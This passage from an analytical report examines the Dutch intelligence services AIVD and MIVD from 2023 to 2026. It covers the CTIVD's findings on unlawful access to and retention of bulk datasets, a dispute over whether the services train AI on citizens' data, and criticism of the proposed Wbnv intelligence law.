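The conflict matters less for the advice the AIVD has published. Researchers had already described the five attacks that the 2023 brochure lists, so the AIVD revealed no secret methods, and developers who follow the advice are better protected whatever its motives. The greater worry is that the AIVD might leave out a weakness because it wants to exploit it. Outsiders can check for this only by comparing its advice with that of others, which would not reveal a weakness known only to intelligence services. The 2023 brochure omits subjects that the British principles cover, but it refers readers to those principles, so the AIVD was probably not trying to hide them. The CTIVD might not object to an omission either, since technical advice can be lawful but incomplete.

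Advising companies can also lead to a two-way exchange of information. In 2023 the AIVD began sharing threat information with Cyclotron, a partnership of public and private organisations. It had never shared such information with private parties before. It now wants to exchange analyses of malware and suspicious domain names with companies so that both sides can understand attacks better. In February 2025 the CTIVD told parliament that it was concerned that this kind of cooperation lacked a legal basis, and asked for a framework that would let people foresee what it involves. Companies that ask the AIVD for help have an interest in knowing what it may do with the information they provide. The AIVD responded by announcing public policy rules for early 2026, and the government intends to develop the legal framework further when it revises the Wiv 2017.

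## The service's own staff, data and AI from 2023 to 2026

The AIVD has disclosed little about its technical staff since the 2023 brochure. The whole service employs 2,800 people, according to a Delft University of Technology careers page, but that figure does not show how many are data scientists. More is public about how the staff handle data, because the CTIVD investigated this in 2026 and two ministers then had to answer for the results in parliament.

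### Staff and in-house software

Heerma (2026), the minister of the Interior, and his colleague at Defence wrote in answers to parliamentary questions on 26 August 2026 that the AIVD and MIVD develop many of their operational information systems themselves, because of the particular nature of their work. The services must therefore still employ a good number of software developers. The ministers did not say how many, or how many people work on machine learning.

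Members of parliament had asked whether failings in the handling of personal data came from a lack of capacity or expertise, poor management or something else. The ministers blamed scattered data, scattered rules and the resulting paperwork, which together make human error more likely. They did not say whether a lack of expertise contributed. They said repairs to the IT systems would take time and capacity, so developers' time is evidently one of the constraints.

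At the AIVD's request, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that studies the effects of technology on society, also published a study in December 2025 that touches on the skills needed to analyse bulk data. Staff at the two services now receive training in recognising bulk datasets, and legal departments advise them when they take in new data. Since April 2023 the services have had a system for reporting breaches of the rules, which the CTIVD monitors.

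### The CTIVD's investigation of bulk datasets

Report 84, the CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), is the most detailed public evidence on data handling in this period. The committee adopted it on 11 June 2026, and the ministers sent it to parliament on 1 July. It has no secret version or annex, which is unusual for this subject.

Bulk datasets mostly concern people of no interest to the services. They are too large for staff to go through item by item, and some have millions of rows. Examples include a telecom provider's subscriber register, the Dutch vehicle register and airline passenger data. The services get these datasets from informants, other government bodies, foreign partners and commercial sellers, and by hacking or through agents.

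The committee examined what the services do with a dataset once they have it. It left out acquisition, sharing with foreign services, and data from bulk interception, which fall under stricter rules. Report 84 therefore does not cover the old dispute about article 50 and the automated analysis of intercepted metadata. The services and their overseers had still not resolved that dispute when a temporary law on cyber investigations and bulk datasets took effect in July 2024.

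The CTIVD accepts that the datasets are useful. Location data from one of them helped the AIVD identify Dutch people who had travelled to join IS. But the use of bulk datasets has grown considerably over the years, more and more departments work with them, and different rules apply depending on how the services obtained the data. As a result, the data is fragmented and nobody manages it centrally. Departments had their own working methods, some of them unlawful, and did not always recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, which left unrecognised collections without the protection that the rules prescribe.

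Control over access to bulk data was a serious weakness. The services must place each bulk dataset under a standard, restricted or strictly restricted regime, depending on how much its use intrudes on people's privacy. The committee found several cases in which employees could access data under the two stricter regimes although they were not authorised, or no longer were, and it called these cases unlawful. It also found that the logging did not adequately protect against unauthorised use, and wanted the services to be able to establish afterwards who had seen or used which data.

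Its specialists had found much the same problem in 2019, and the remedy resembles the one that AIVD developers were working on then. Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), in *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, describe an application in development that will automatically tie data access to the duration of a permission and the authorisations that go with it. This may not be the same project, and the amount of data has grown since 2019, but after seven years the services had still not finished a basic form of internal control.

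The services had also missed deadlines for reviewing some datasets obtained under general powers, for example from an informant or a seller. Some reviews were late and others had not taken place. The services must review these datasets within 36, 24 or 12 months, with the shortest period for the most intrusive data. They must destroy datasets obtained under special powers, such as hacking, after eighteen months unless the minister grants another year. The CTIVD can overrule such an extension, and the minister can then appeal.

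Some of the findings favour the services. The CTIVD studied a small number of datasets in more detail, including the logs of their use, and found no irregularities and no sign of improper algorithms being used. It considered the legal safeguards sufficient and saw the main risks in how the services applied them. Several breaches came to light because the services reported them. The committee directs most of its criticism at "the services" jointly, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AIVD did better or worse than the MIVD.

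The ministers' tone became more reassuring over the summer. In July they accepted that more structural measures were necessary. In August they repeated this, but also told parliament that staff generally comply with the safeguards and that "adequate controls" exist where technology cannot enforce the safeguards. The August statement is hard to reconcile with the CTIVD's finding of serious procedural and technical shortcomings in access management.

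### What AI changes

The CTIVD warns that AI and other forms of automated data analysis can make bulk datasets more effective but also increase the intrusion on privacy. It gives little technical detail, but its assessment of current practice helps explain the concern. In the cases it studied, employees looked up specific characteristics, such as the name linked to a telephone number. The committee considered this proportionate because staff did not examine everyone else in the dataset.

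That argument is much weaker for a program that looks for unknown threats. To find people whose travel resembles that of known spies, for example, the program has to compare the journeys of every passenger in the dataset, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with espionage. It may find someone no analyst would have thought to look up, but it will also flag innocent people with unusual travel habits. Because article 60 forbids purely automated decisions, an employee must then look into the people flagged, which is itself an intrusion.

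Combining datasets adds to the problem. A subscriber register, which links names to telephone numbers, can be combined with telephone location data to reveal where a named person sleeps, works and worships. The CTIVD therefore recommended a framework for deciding when to assess datasets in combination. Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius rejected only this recommendation outright. They argued that the rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that the proposal could bring even fairly harmless datasets under a stricter regime. The second argument is a fair practical objection, since almost any dataset reveals more when combined with another. But as the services get better at combining data automatically, separate assessments will become a poorer measure of the real intrusion.

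### Datasets outside the rules

Some departments did not apply the bulk rules to certain datasets at all. The services argued that they used these datasets only to support their work, not directly for intelligence. So they set no access regime, did not apply the legal retention periods and did not reduce the data to what they needed. Only a limited number of employees could see the data, because the services had separated these employees' duties from those of the intelligence teams.

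The CTIVD considered the separation of duties a reasonable protection in practice, but judged the exemption unlawful because neither the law nor the temporary regulation on bulk datasets makes an exception for support. The committee recommended that the services bring this use within the rules. If the use proved necessary, it recommended that the government consider a legal basis in the new law that would define what counts as support and set safeguards. The committee also questioned how wide the category should be, since using data to exercise a power could count as carrying out the services' tasks.

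In their letter of 1 July, the ministers described the exempted datasets as mostly technical, with very little personal data. A long-standing policy allowed the services to treat four kinds of data separately: data for enriching other information, test data, data for technical or cryptological research, and data they need to exercise their powers. The intrusion on privacy had to be small, and staff could not pass the data in bulk to intelligence teams. If a dataset went directly to an intelligence investigation, the normal rules applied.

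The ministers agreed with the CTIVD that this policy had no legal basis. They promised to address it in the new law and wanted to discuss with the committee how to handle the period until then, which suggests that they expected the practice to continue in some form. Their description makes the practice sound less intrusive than the CTIVD's does. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a file of technical data can contain few names and still concern a great many people. Outsiders cannot check either description because they have no list of the datasets.

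### The dispute over training AI

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, makes a more specific accusation in its commentary *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in*. It writes that the services "appear to be training their own AI" with citizens' data, which it says they are not allowed to do. It does not cite a passage in the CTIVD's report.

The likely source is a sentence in the committee's chapter on the use of bulk datasets. The CTIVD mentions using data to improve "models or applications" as an example of support. That could well mean training AI, but it could also mean testing ordinary software. If AIVD developers had a program that recognises different spellings of the same Russian name, for example, they could train a machine learning model on millions of names from a bulk dataset, so that it learns which spellings belong together.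 They could also improve the program without training AI, by running the same names through its fixed, hand-written rules to see how often they fail.

The ministers' explanation does not settle the matter either. Their letter does not list training among the four kinds of exempted use, although "technical research" is broad enough to include it. Their August answers do not mention AI, but neither did the questions. The CTIVD's finding that there were no signs of improper algorithms does not clear the services, because it covered a selection of datasets that staff consulted for intelligence work and not the exempted ones.

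Bits of Freedom overstates the legal point. The CTIVD objected that the services used the data without the required safeguards. It did not rule out all use of personal data to improve a model, and it suggested that the government consider a legal basis for supporting uses. If developers trained a model on one of the exempted datasets, they broke the rules on access, retention and data reduction. Even with a dataset that met all those rules, the services would have to show that the training had a specific purpose, was necessary and was proportionate to the intrusion. The committee's finding on support does not settle whether they could.

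The same commentary alleges that the services seem to buy data from data breaches. The public evidence for this is somewhat stronger. The CTIVD criticised the services for sometimes labelling leaked or commercially sold data as publicly accessible, and the ministers defended that label as a possibility. This confirms that the services hold leaked data and buy data, but not necessarily that they buy leaked data.

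The accusation about AI training is plausible but unproven. The AIVD could answer much of it without revealing an operation by stating whether it trains models on bulk datasets and under which rules.

### The proposed new law

The government wants to replace the Wiv 2017 altogether. On 20 August 2026, the Rathenau Instituut's *Herziening van de Wiv 2017* advised parliament to set limits on the services' use of new data sources and technology. Eight days later, the government opened a public consultation on a bill for the protection of national security by the intelligence and security services (Wbnv in Dutch).

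Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026), the official announcement, gives speed as the main reason for the bill. The services now need an outside review before each hack. Under the bill, they could act faster when it is obvious who the adversary is. They would also get more room to work with banks, universities and online platforms, which often hold relevant information. In return, the government promises new safeguards for bulk data and for technologies such as AI. A single body, the College van Toetsing en Toezicht, would take over review and oversight and could stop unlawful investigations. If a service disagreed with one of its binding rulings, a court would decide.

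The announcement does not describe the safeguards for AI or mention training models. Bert Hubert, a former AIVD employee and former overseer according to EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* (2026), disputes that the safeguards exist. He writes in *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (2026) that the bill removes the rules on AI, and that the merged oversight body would have 30 percent fewer members than the two existing committees combined. His overview also has a heading on eavesdropping and hacking in support of the services' tasks, so the bill may go beyond giving the services a legal basis for using data they already hold. Hubert fiercely opposes the bill and warned that his first reading of its more than 400 pages might contain mistakes.

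The overseers are more restrained but share part of the criticism. In a joint statement with the TIB, the CTIVD (2026) said the bill was out of balance because it extended powers and reduced safeguards. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026), both committees questioned whether several parts were necessary and proportionate, including those on bulk data and on automation such as AI. They also thought the new oversight body would get too little money and too few people. Defence minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had called the proposed oversight "robust". The committees have an institutional interest in a well-funded successor, but they know better than anyone outside the services how much work the existing rules require.

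In October two privacy groups, Privacy First and Bits of Freedom, also objected to the bill. Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026) reported that both feared it would allow experiments with AI. Privacy First (2026) described the bill as much more far-reaching than the current law. It also objected that the services could collect data about someone's sex life where this was "unavoidable". The Wiv 2017 already allows the services to process such data alongside other data when they cannot avoid it.

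A legal basis for support would solve only part of the problem with AI training. If the services must destroy a dataset after eighteen months, the law should also make clear whether they may keep a model they trained on it. An employee with access to the model might be able to recover some of the data long after the service had deleted the original file, using an inversion attack of the kind described in the 2023 brochure.

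The bill was still a draft in mid-October 2026. The government must consider the consultation responses and decide whether to change the text before parliament can vote on it. Until a new law takes effect, the services must still follow the Wiv 2017 and the temporary rules on bulk datasets.
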